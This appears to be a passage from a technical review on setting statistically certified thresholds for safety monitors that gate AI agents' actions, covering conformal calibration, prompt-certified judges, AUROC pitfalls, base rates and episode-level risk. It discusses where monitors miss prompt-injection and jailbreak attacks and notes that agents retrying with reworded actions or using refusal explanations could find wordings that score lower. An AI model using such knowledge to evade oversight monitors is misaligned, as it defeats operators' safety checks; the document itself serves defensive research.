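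*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) fixes this by using the ranking of the scores. For a gate, suppose the operator sets the threshold at the (*k* + 1)th lowest score among *n* dangerous examples, so that the gate misses *k* of them. The true miss rate exceeds *α* only if at most *k* of the *n* examples fell in the lowest-scoring *α* share of all dangerous actions. The probability of that is P(Binomial(*n*, *α*) ≤ *k*), the same expression as in the Clopper–Pearson bound. The operator chooses the largest *k* for which this probability is at most *δ*. The paper notes that if the most extreme score (here the lowest) cannot meet this requirement, no other score can, so the method needs a minimum sample size.

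An operator can adjust the threshold of a single monitor and still use the ordinary bound, but can't do so when choosing among 20 prompts. Bates and colleagues explain the difference by monotonicity. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so there is one boundary threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly *α*, and every higher threshold is worse. Their procedure starts from the lowest threshold and raises it only while the upper bound on the miss rate stays below *α*. It can pass the boundary only if the bound at that one point is wrong, which has probability at most *δ* however many thresholds the operator looks at.

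Prompts have no such order, because one prompt can catch leaks that another misses and the reverse. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, handle this by treating each candidate as a hypothesis to be tested:

1. List the candidates before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, assume that its miss rate is above *α*, and calculate how likely it would then be to do as well as it did. With 0-or-1 losses, this is at most P(Binomial(*n*, *α*) ≤ *k*).
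3. Certify the candidates for which this probability is at most *δ*/*N*, where *N* is the number of candidates. This is the Bonferroni correction.
4. Pick any certified candidate, for instance the one that blocks the least safe work. The operator may use the same data to choose, since with probability 1 − *δ* every certified candidate meets the limit.

With the correction, the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. To certify a 5% limit after a perfect run, an operator needs 59 examples for one candidate, 117 for 20 and 194 for 1,000.

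An operator who can guess beforehand which candidates are safest can avoid the correction by testing them in that order, each at the full *δ*, and stopping at the first failure. A bad candidate can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most *δ*. The order must not depend on the calibration data, and a poor order may end the search early.

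Both repairs require the operator to choose a limit in advance. An operator may prefer to see how many safe emails each threshold would block before deciding whether to set that limit at 2% or 5%. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives upper bounds that hold for a range of thresholds at once, so the operator can pick any threshold in that range after looking at the data, and the bound for that threshold still applies.

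### A comparison on language-model outputs

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested how much performance a monitor loses in practice when it has to meet the stronger guarantee. Their monitor gives each step of a language model's output a safety score as it appears, and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold in two ways, by conformal risk control and by a high-confidence bound, and compared both with the e-valuator, a more elaborate method that uses a sequential hypothesis test. At each step, the e-valuator estimates how much better the scores so far fit an unsafe output than a safe one, and it raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence is strong enough.

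The first test used two models' solutions to mathematics problems and counted wrong solutions as "unsafe". Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Other tests used harmful text, including conversations in which people had tried to get a model to misbehave.

The main experiments limited false alarms, and both simple thresholds stayed within their limits. One version of the e-valuator exceeded its limit at the 5% and 10% settings on Mistral's solutions. The e-valuator has an exact guarantee only if the probabilities it uses are correct, and in practice it has to estimate them from data.

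At the same limit on false alarms, the high-confidence threshold caught fewer wrong solutions than the conformal one, as expected from a more cautious setting. Both raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, earlier than the e-valuators did. An early alarm is useful in a gate if stopping halfway prevents the harm.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The methods caught nearly all unsafe outputs on one harmful-text dataset, using a monitor trained for the task. They caught fewer than 80% on the provoked conversations, using the general-purpose monitor Llama Guard.

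Schirmer and colleagues also tested a guarantee that limits missed detections instead of false alarms. A safety gate needs this kind of guarantee, but they tested it only on mathematics. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when that limit was strict. Being able to limit misses is an advantage of the simple thresholds over the e-valuator, which can only limit false alarms.

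### Certifying a monitor's instructions

When a monitor returns only a verdict, the operator can't adjust a threshold but can still change the prompt. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose a prompt with a guaranteed limit on missed attacks. The paper tests the method on four detection tasks. Two involve planted or malicious instructions, one involves leaks of confidential system prompts, and one involves leaks of personal information.

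The simpler method, CPS, applies *Learn then Test* directly. An automatic prompt writer produces 20 prompts from training data. CPS then uses separate data to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt, and picks the certified prompt that lets through the most safe inputs. The allowed failure probability is 10% overall, which the Bonferroni correction divides into 0.5% for each prompt.

The certification sets held 903, 149, 140 and 889 malicious examples. With 149 examples and a 10% limit, a prompt tested alone can miss 9 attacks and still pass. If it is one of 20 candidates, it can miss only 5, an observed rate of 3.4%. The correction for testing 20 prompts matters less with 903 examples, where a prompt can pass with an observed rate of about 7%. Across the two instruction-detection datasets, two judge models and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12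 cases, 3 of them at the strictest limit, 10%.

The second method, CRISP, certified a prompt in all 12 cases. It rewrites prompts based on earlier results, aiming for fewer misses if a prompt failed and fewer false blocks if it passed. A Bonferroni correction over a fixed list doesn't work here, because the certification data influence which prompts get written. CRISP therefore limits how much information from those data reaches the search. It first computes a bound on the training data and then checks it against the certification set. If the check succeeds, the search receives only that result. If it fails, the search receives a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed allowance, and it must stop when the allowance runs out.

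Every certified prompt met its limit on test data. The results for CRISP with the judge gpt-5.4-mini, on the larger instruction-detection dataset, show the price of a strict limit:

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in testing | Safe inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

To test the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of that dataset, using an older judge. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in 49 splits at the 20% limit and in all 50 at the 30% limit, and the test miss rate was within the limit every time. The miss rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the limits. The method is therefore conservative, since a less cautious prompt could have met the same limit and blocked less.

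Limits of 10% to 30% are loose for a gate on irreversible actions. In the smaller datasets, the number of attacks restricts how low the limit can go. With 149 attacks and 20 candidate prompts, even a prompt that missed nothing could not be certified below about 3.5%. With 903 attacks, a perfect prompt could reach 0.6%, so the limit there was loose because the prompts missed attacks. Jawad and colleagues also state that a certificate can become invalid if the attacks, the users or the judge model change, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt.

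### A bound without held-out data

Labelled examples of danger are scarce, so an operator may not want to hold any back from training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the same examples both to train a monitor and to bound its error rate. To compensate for the lack of fresh examples, a PAC-Bayes bound adds a penalty for the complexity of what the model learned.

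The charge works like a very large Bonferroni correction. Training a monitor amounts to picking one out of a huge number of possible monitors. If a computer file of *b* bits is enough to record everything the monitor learned, there were at most 2ᵇ possibilities of that length. Let *r̂* be the error rate on the *n* training examples and *r* the true error rate. Apart from a few extra bits for encoding the file's length, the bound is

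kl(*r̂* ‖ *r*) ≤ [*b* ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2*n*))/*δ*)] / *n*,

where kl(*r̂* ‖ *r*) = *r̂* ln(*r̂*/*r*) + (1 − *r̂*) ln((1 − *r̂*)/(1 − *r*)) measures how far apart the two rates are. The largest *r* that satisfies the inequality is the certified limit. If the training error is zero, the left side becomes −ln(1 − *r*), and the formula is nearly the perfect-run calculation with a correction for 2ᵇ candidates.

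The bound is useful only if *b* is small compared with *n*. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. On the largest dataset, which had about 300,000 examples, these weights still took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to record. The certified limit was 100% in every case, which rules out nothing. Lamb and colleagues therefore trained only a few numbers and rounded them coarsely. For one monitor with 8 billion parameters, the smallest version of this update takes 80 bits.

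With these tiny updates the bounds became informative. The ranges below cover five monitors, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error rate in testing | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

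The restriction costs some accuracy. On BeaverTails, the test error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA.

The larger problem for a gate is that the bound covers the overall error rate, which combines misses and false blocks. A monitor that approves everything can therefore meet the limit when unsafe outputs are rare, just as it can meet a limit on the harm rate. Applying the theorem to the dangerous examples alone would bound the miss rate, but *n* would then be the number of dangerous examples, so the limit would be looser.

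Holding some data out is often better than using PAC-Bayes. In the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, ordinary held-out bounds became tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds once the operator set aside about 10% of the two smaller datasets, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two approaches stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. PAC-Bayes is most useful to an operator who has only a few hundred examples and can't hold out 80 of them. PAC-Bayes certificates apply only while the monitored model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same.

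### What if the labels are wrong?

Each of these bounds limits how often the gate disagrees with the labels in the data. In the mathematics test by Schirmer and colleagues, the labels came from another language model, o3-mini, which compared each final answer with the correct solution. That is fairly easy, but deciding whether an email discloses somebody's illness is harder, and people will label some emails incorrectly.

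The dangerous emails that labellers mistake for safe ones are the main concern, because they never enter the set of dangerous examples. Suppose 1,000 emails are leaks and the labellers recognise only 950. The operator calibrates on leaks like those 950 and certifies a miss rate of at most 1% among them, which allows 9.5 misses. That bound doesn't cover the other 50, and the gate may well miss them all, since leaks that are hard for a person to spot may be hard for the monitor too. The true miss rate could then be 59.5 in 1,000, or about 6%.

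In general, if labellers overlook a share *η* of the real dangers, the most that a certified limit of *α* can establish is

true miss rate ≤ (1 − *η*)*α* + *η*.

With *η* at 5%, tightening the certified limit from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times as many examples but lowers the true limit only from 5.95% to about 5.1%. No number of examples labelled in the same way could bring the true limit below 5%.

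The opposite mistake, labelling safe emails as leaks, mostly causes the gate to block harmless work. If 10% of the emails labelled as leaks are harmless, a gate that judged every email correctly would seem to miss 10% of leaks and would fail a 5% limit. The operator would have to lower the threshold until the gate blocked at least half of those harmless emails, along with others like them. The safety guarantee weakens only slightly. In the worst case, all the permitted misses are real leaks, and the limit on the miss rate among correctly labelled leaks rises from 5% to 5%/0.9, or about 5.6%.

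An operator can estimate *η* by planting known leaks in the labellers' queue and counting how many they overlook. The perfect-run calculation applies here too, so if labellers catch all 59 of 59 planted leaks, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that they overlook at most 5% of leaks of that kind. But the operator can only plant leaks that somebody has recognised, so the test can't measure how often labellers overlook leaks that nobody has recognised.

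## How much safe work must a gate block to keep its bound?

Calibration changes a monitor's threshold but not its scores. A monitor that is worse at separating safe work from unsafe work can therefore have the same guarantee about misses as a better one, but only by blocking far more safe work.

Ray tested four sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5 as monitors on 60 labelled tool calls. The table shows the average share of safe actions that each one blocked after conformal calibration.

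| Size of monitor (parameters) | 10% limit on misses | 20% limit | 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 58% | 15% | 9% |
| 7 billion | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Every monitor kept its average miss rate within every limit, but the smallest monitor did so by blocking everything, because its scores were little better than random. With only 60 actions, the gap between 3% and 4% is probably due to chance, but the gap between 3% and 58% is too large to dismiss that way.

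### The cheapest rule for a given miss rate

Suppose a monitor can sort emails into four kinds. In the invented figures below, each kind's likelihood ratio is its share of all leaks divided by its share of all safe emails. The last two columns give the error rates of a gate that blocks the emails in that row and every row above it.

| What the email contains | Share of leaks | Share of safe emails | Likelihood ratio | Miss rate | False-block rate |
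|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card or account number | 60% | 1% | 60 | 40% | 1% |
| A name with a home address | 25% | 5% | 5 | 15% | 6% |
| A person described but not named | 10% | 24% | 0.42 | 5% | 30% |
| None of these | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 0% | 100% |

If the limit falls between two rows, the gate can block a random part of one row. Blocking half of the third row gives a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 18%.

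In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the rule with the lowest false-block rate for any permitted miss rate. The rule blocks every case whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold, no case below it, and a random share of the cases exactly at it.

To catch one more leak in every hundred, the gate must block another 0.2% of safe emails if it finds the leak in the second row, 2.4% in the third and 14% in the fourth. If a rule blocks part of the fourth row while letting through part of the second, the operator can block more of the second and less of the fourth, catching just as many leaks while blocking fewer safe emails. When no such swap is left, the rule blocks emails in order of their likelihood ratios.

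The Neyman–Pearson frontier is the curve showing the lowest false-block rate possible at each permitted miss rate. It gets steeper as the limit tightens, because the gate first catches the leaks it can stop while blocking the least safe email. In the example, cutting the miss rate from 15% to 5% raises the share of safe email blocked by 24 percentage points, and cutting it from 5% to zero raises it by another 70.

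A threshold on a monitor's score reaches the frontier only if the score rises with the likelihood ratio. If the monitor scored the third row higher than the second, a gate with a 15% limit would have to block 30% of safe emails instead of 6%. Its conformal guarantee would still be valid. As Ray points out, it covers the risk of a miss, not the distance from the frontier.

### Why more processing may not help

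Ray uses the lemma to show that no rule, ensemble or wrapper can do better than the frontier for the information it uses. If the gate receives one score from one monitor, the operator can't lower the frontier by rescaling that score, converting it to a probability or passing it through another program.

Two monitors together can beat either one alone because the second adds another score. But if both take only the body of the email as input, no combination of them can beat the frontier for that text. For example, an email with a patient's test results is fine to send to the patient's doctor but would be a leak if sent to a stranger. Monitors can't separate these cases unless their input includes the recipient.

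The same limit applies to monitors that read activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that a fixed model's activations are a function of what it has read, so they contain no information that the input lacks. Activations may still be easier to use than the input or require less computation.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a bound for any monitor that sees a single record of what happened. In terms of the two error rates, it is

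miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the records of safe and dangerous cases. It is 0 if the two kinds of record look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. In the table of emails, TV is 0.79, and blocking the first two rows gives 15% + 6% = 21%, the minimum. When TV is 0, a gate that misses only 5% of dangerous actions must block at least 95% of safe ones.

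### Twenty-three monitors on AgentDojo

In a larger test, Ray used AgentDojo, which, like InjecAgent, tests agents against planted instructions. Twenty-three monitors, including open and closed language models and dedicated safety classifiers, scored the same 132 instructions. Of these, 97 were users' tasks, which counted as safe, and 35 were attackers' goals. The monitors saw only the short text of each instruction, without tool calls or history. Ray split the instructions in half 500 times, each time calibrating on one half and measuring errors on the other.

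At a 5% limit, every threshold blocked everything because the sample was too small. The conformal rule needs at least 19 dangerous examples at that limit, and it had only half of the 35, which is 17 or 18.

At a 10% limit on the miss rate, Google's open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the users' tasks (95% interval 66% to 90%). The small sample was part of the reason it blocked so many. With 17 or 18 calibration examples, one miss would push the conformal bound above 10%, so the threshold could be no higher than the lowest attack score in the calibration half. At a 20% limit, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but its upper bound was 26.4%, so the true rate may have exceeded the limit.

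A larger sample reduces the amount of safe work a gate must block, but does not eliminate it. Ray also tested eight monitors on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. At a 10% limit, they blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless tasks. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

On AgentDojo, though, a better model might not have helped much, because some of the attackers' goals that received low scores had nothing in their text to show where they came from. For example, a request to send money to a certain account is legitimate if the user wrote it but an attack if it came from a web page.

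### Showing the monitor more

Lowering the frontier itself requires giving the monitor more relevant information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A monitor that sees only the call can do no better than guess which case is unauthorised, so it would rank that case higher half the time.

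Ray then added the source of each instruction to the input for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised case higher in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for the 3-billion model and stayed at 50% for the 0.5-billion model. The extra information made a much better gate possible, but only with the largest model.

Xu studied a leak that may not show in a single record. For example, an assistant that serves several customers might answer one customer's request for their delivery address with another customer's address, and the reply would look normal. The system can expose the leak by running the request again with the other customer's data changed and checking whether the answer changes.

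Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of safe replies allowed, so guessing scores 50%. Language models scored 50.4% when they had to imagine the second run and 90.0% when they had a real second run and a rule for comparing the answers.

Comparing a reply with the second run can also block safe work, because language models reword their answers from one run to the next. A monitor that compared whole replies flagged 75.7% of the clean ones. A monitor that compared only the requested detail avoided nearly all of these false alarms, but it missed 98.6% of the leaks that appeared elsewhere in the reply. A gate could use this method only if the system can rehearse the action without carrying it out.

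Monitors can also fail to use information they already have. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. In a related experiment, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models had been far from the frontier, so a better instruction reduced the safe work a gate must block without any new information about the case.

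### Why AUROC does not settle the cost

Papers often describe a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of dangerous actions caught against the share of safe actions blocked, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random dangerous action scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

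But a gate uses a single threshold, and monitors with the same AUROC can block very different shares of safe actions. Suppose 10% of safe actions score above every dangerous one, and the other 90% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.90, and the gate can catch every dangerous action by blocking 10% of safe ones. If instead 10% of dangerous actions score below every safe one, and the other 90% score above them all, the AUROC is still 0.90, but a gate that may miss at most 5% of dangerous actions has to block every safe one.

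Real monitors differ in this way too. These are Ray's results on InjecAgent at a 10% limit on misses:

| Monitor | AUROC | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 25% |
| Command A | 0.92 | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 56% |

The test had only 17 safe instructions, so the percentages are rough. Still, three monitors with the same AUROC blocked from a quarter to more than half of those instructions, and the monitor with the lowest AUROC blocked fewer of them than three other monitors did.

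Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found even larger gaps among detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse. On Llama-3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for a certain family of jailbreaks, yet it caught 0.2% of them at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11.4% of that family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The attacks had such similar scores that a small change in the threshold caught nearly all of them.

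In that last case, an operator who limits misses would find a threshold that blocks little safe work, while an operator with a strict 5% limit on false alarms would not. Results were worse overall. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, no detector that read a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve families.

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the scores by changing the example attacks that the detector used for comparison. On Llama-3, adding examples that resembled the missed family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Improving a monitor's detection of one kind of attack can therefore weaken its detection of others.

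An operator comparing monitors therefore needs to know what share of safe work each one blocks at the intended limit on misses. Tong and colleagues' plot, the NP-ROC band, helps operators make this comparison and choose the limit.

### A high AUROC and no detections

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that a monitor with a good AUROC can perform badly at a fixed threshold. In its AgentDojo test, monitors had to predict whether an agent that had just read a planted instruction in a tool result would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a detection if the monitor flagged any harmful attempt, and as a false alarm if it flagged any safe one.

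The thresholds, set using 100 calibration cases, limited false alarms with 95% confidence. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92. Of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt, it detected none at its threshold for 5% false alarms and four at its threshold for 10%.

Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the limit on false alarms applied to all the safe attempts in a case together, which forces the threshold higher. Three other monitors, which used the visible text, the activations at the end of the request, or both, also detected only one or two cases at the 5% setting.

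At the 10% setting, these three monitors detected 20 to 22 of the 38 cases, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% to 20%, about twice the limit. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the monitor with the 18.7% rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of a rate that high. The two distributions probably differed, which violates the assumption behind the limit.

A gate built on any of these three monitors would need a lower threshold to catch 95% of the harmful cases, so it would raise false alarms in at least 18.7% of the cases with safe attempts, and presumably many more. The evidence is thin because the study had only 38 harmful cases, just under the planned minimum of 40, and all of them came from one type of attack on one small agent.

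The same study tested a monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training it to do well at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% setting detected fewer refusals than before, so the technique isn't a reliable improvement.

### When almost every action is safe

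In the earlier table of 1,000 emails, where one in 20 was dangerous, about 30% of the blocks were wrong. That share grows as dangerous actions become rarer. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a gate misses 10% of dangerous actions and blocks 1% of safe ones. Over a million actions, it would do the following:

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
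| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 blocks are justified, or about one in 112. Catching all 100 dangerous actions would raise this only to 100 of 10,099, or about one in 101. For half of the blocks to be justified, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one safe action in 11,000.

Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. The argument applies equally to newer detectors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for planted instructions, 89.3% of one detector's alarms would be correct if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7.0% if one in 1,000 were.

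A gate can be worth using even if few of its blocks are justified. The gate in the table stops about 111 safe actions for every dangerous one. That may be acceptable if a wrong block delays the agent by a few seconds while it redrafts and a leak exposes hundreds of customers, but not if each wrong block ends a task that somebody needed.

The false-block rate also depends on which safe actions the agent proposes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector on records of finished runs. At one threshold, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, 11.7% of its alerts would be correct if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator who measures false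 blocks only on routine work may therefore badly underestimate them for users whose legitimate tasks look suspicious.

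## Does a bound on one action cover a whole task?

A limit on the miss rate for single actions does not carry over to a whole task. An agent may propose several dangerous actions in one task, and one miss can be enough to cause harm. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of missing each dangerous action, and a task contains 10 of them. If the misses are independent, the gate lets at least one through in about 40% of such tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 dangerous actions, the figure is 64%.

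But the misses may not be independent. Take 100 episodes with 10 dangerous actions each, and suppose the gate misses 50 of the 1,000. The gate fails in 5% of episodes if all 50 misses fall in the same five, and in 50% if no two fall in the same episode. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that, in general, with *n* chances to miss at a rate of *p* each, the failure rate per episode can be anywhere from *p* to *np*, capped at 100%. Testing more single actions can't narrow this range, because such tests don't show which misses fall in the same episode.

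Misses seem likely to cluster somewhat within episodes. The gate that misses every leak in Welsh, from the earlier example, would miss all ten leaks in a Welsh episode and none in an English one.

### Misses, false blocks and retries

Most episodes contain few dangerous actions or none. Ray assumes that each action is dangerous with probability *q*, independently of the others, and gives the chance of at least one miss in *H* actions as 1 − (1 − *qβ*)ᴴ, where *β* is the gate's miss rate. With 100 actions, a 5% miss rate and 1% of actions dangerous, the chance is 4.9%. If an attacker takes over the agent and every action is dangerous, the chance rises to 99.4%.

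False blocks compound faster in ordinary use because most actions are safe. A gate with a false-block rate of 2% will wrongly block something in about 64% of runs with 50 safe actions, again assuming independence. An operator can directly limit the chance of a false block over a whole run by calibrating on whole runs. *E-valuator* (2025) takes this approach, limiting the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

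Retries give the gate more chances to miss the same danger. *OSGuard* allows an agent up to three proposals before it must move on. If the agent rewords the same leak each time, and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each version, the leak gets out 14% of the time. An exact repeat adds less risk, since a monitor with no randomness gives the same input the same score.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) counted retries at a gate built from formally verified rules. When the gate refused without explanation, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or 1.9 attempts per action. When the gate explained its refusals, the model made 1.4 attempts per action. Across all models, explanations also raised the share of denied actions that agents fixed and got approved from 5.5% to 9.1%. With a learned monitor, though, an explanation might also help the agent find a wording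 that scores lower.

### Dividing the budget by the number of steps

The simplest repair is to give each action a share of the risk allowed for the episode. If at most a share *δ* of episodes may contain a miss, and an episode has at most *H* actions, the operator calibrates the gate to a miss rate of *δ*/*H*. Ray's proof uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one event is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

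P(at least one miss) ≤ Σₜ P(action *t* is dangerous) × miss rate ≤ *H* × *δ*/*H* = *δ*.

The bound holds however the misses depend on each other, but it requires a lot of data. Splitting a 5% budget evenly over 100 actions leaves 0.05% for each. Under the conformal rule, 1/(*n* + 1) must be no more than 1/2,000, so the operator needs at least 1,999 dangerous examples and a threshold that catches all of them. If 1% of logged actions are dangerous, the operator must label about 200,000 actions to find that many.

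The split is close to the best possible when misses are independent and dangerous actions are common. In Ray's simulation of 20-step episodes, a 5% budget led to an actual failure rate of 4.9%. The split is more wasteful when most actions are safe, because the last step of the proof treats every action as dangerous. An operator who knew that episodes contained two dangerous actions on average could divide the budget by 2 instead of 100 and would need only 39 examples. But the guarantee would then depend on that average, which attacks and retries can raise.

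### Calibrating on whole episodes

The other repair treats each episode as one example. A gate fails in an episode if any dangerous action scores below the threshold, so only the lowest-scoring dangerous action matters. If an episode's dangerous actions score 0.91, 0.77 and 0.42, the episode's score is 0.42. The operator then applies the conformal rule to these lowest scores. Ray shows that the resulting limit covers the whole episode and does not depend on *H*.

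| Calibration for a 5% limit per episode of 100 actions | Minimum, conformal rule | Minimum at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Split budget | 1,999 dangerous actions | 5,990 dangerous actions |
| Whole episodes | 19 episodes | 59 episodes |

The second method needs fewer examples, but the gate may have to be just as strict. With 10 independent dangerous actions in each episode, a 5% limit per episode requires a miss rate of about 0.51% per action, close to the 0.5% that splitting would give. If misses cluster in a few episodes, the episode data will reflect this, and the operator can use a higher threshold that blocks less safe work. Someone still has to check 1,900 actions to label 19 episodes of 100 actions each.

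The 19 episodes should all contain at least one dangerous action. A harmless episode counts as a success at any threshold, so 19 harmless ones would permit a gate that allows everything. A limit on the harm rate has the same weakness. Calibrating only on episodes with a dangerous action gives a more useful guarantee, which is that the gate fails in at most 5% of such episodes on average.

### What counts as an episode

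*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) defines a run as the user's request, every tool call and its result, and the final response. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as when a bad search result leads to a bad tool call. Only complete runs need to be exchangeable.

Their method combines the step scores into one score for the run, 1 − ∏(1 − *S*ⱼ), so ten steps that each score 0.05 give a total of 0.40. It then uses that total to decide whether to accept the run. A decision at the end would come too late for a gate on emails. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can interrupt a run, but the calibrated guarantee applies to the final decision. Ray's version suits a gate better because it calibrates the threshold that each action must pass.

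The operator also has to decide whether rerunning a failed task starts a new episode. If it does, the 5% limit applies to each attempt, and the risk for the task compounds again. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* avoids this by counting all ten attempts at a case as one unit.

An assistant that runs continuously has no natural point at which an episode ends. Its operator could treat each day as an episode, but a 5% limit on the chance of failure per day would allow at least one failure in about 79% of 30-day months if the days were independent.

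### Certifying a chain of separate components

Some systems combine components that different companies calibrated separately, so nobody can recalibrate them together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a chain of such components. One stage classifies network traffic and the next identifies the variety of attack. Each stage returns a set of possible labels, and conformal calibration limits the probability that the set omits the correct label to 5%.

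Adding the two limits gives 10% for the chain. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, both stages were right in 92.7% of cases on average, compared with the 90% that the sum guarantees. The sum is pessimistic because it counts a case twice when both stages fail. The exact rate is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *q*₁₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates of the stages and *q*₁₂ is the share of cases in which both fail.

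Li used fresh labelled cases to try to prove a lower limit than the sum of the two stages' limits. Applying the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of cases in which either stage failed gave an average limit of 8.6%. Bounding each stage and the overlap separately gave 9.9%, so almost all of the gain depended on considering both stages' results together. With roughly a tenth of the data, the first method gave 12.4%, which is worse than adding the limits.

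With three stages, subtracting every pairwise overlap is a mistake. Suppose all three fail on the same 5% of cases. The sum is 15%, and the three overlaps also total 15%, so the formula gives zero when the true rate is 5%. Li instead uses a bound that subtracts only enough overlaps to link the stages without forming a loop. In this example it subtracts two, which gives the correct 5%. Even knowing every pairwise overlap exactly may not determine the chain's failure rate. Li constructs two chains in which each stage fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, yet one chain fails in 73% of cases and the other in 96%.

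On one dataset the two stages' failures were almost uncorrelated, while on the other the correlation averaged 0.58. Using a different model for each stage made little difference, which suggests that some cases were hard for every model. Correlation lowers the failure rate of a chain in which either failure is enough to cause harm, but it makes a second monitor less useful as a backup. If two monitors each miss 5% of leaks, 0.25% of leaks get past both when the misses are independent, and about 1.7% do when the correlation is 0.3.

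### How a block changes what happens next

The methods described so far use examples collected before the operator installs the gate. But a blocked agent tries something else, so its later actions may differ from any of those examples.

Ray illustrates this with two systems that look identical until a gate intervenes. Each proposes two actions per episode. The monitor is useless and gives every action the same score. I​n the version below, the probabilities are invented:

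- The first action is dangerous 20% of the time in both systems.
- If the gate allows the first action, the second is always safe in both systems.
- If the gate blocks the first action, system A proposes a safe second action, while system B proposes one that is dangerous 30% of the time.

An operator who tolerates no misses has to block the first action in both systems. In A, the gate can then allow the second action, so it blocks an average of 0.8 safe actions per episode. In B, it must block the second action too, which raises the average to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Logs collected without a gate would be the same for both systems, because the systems differ only after a block. The operator therefore couldn't determine which average to expect from those logs, however many there were.

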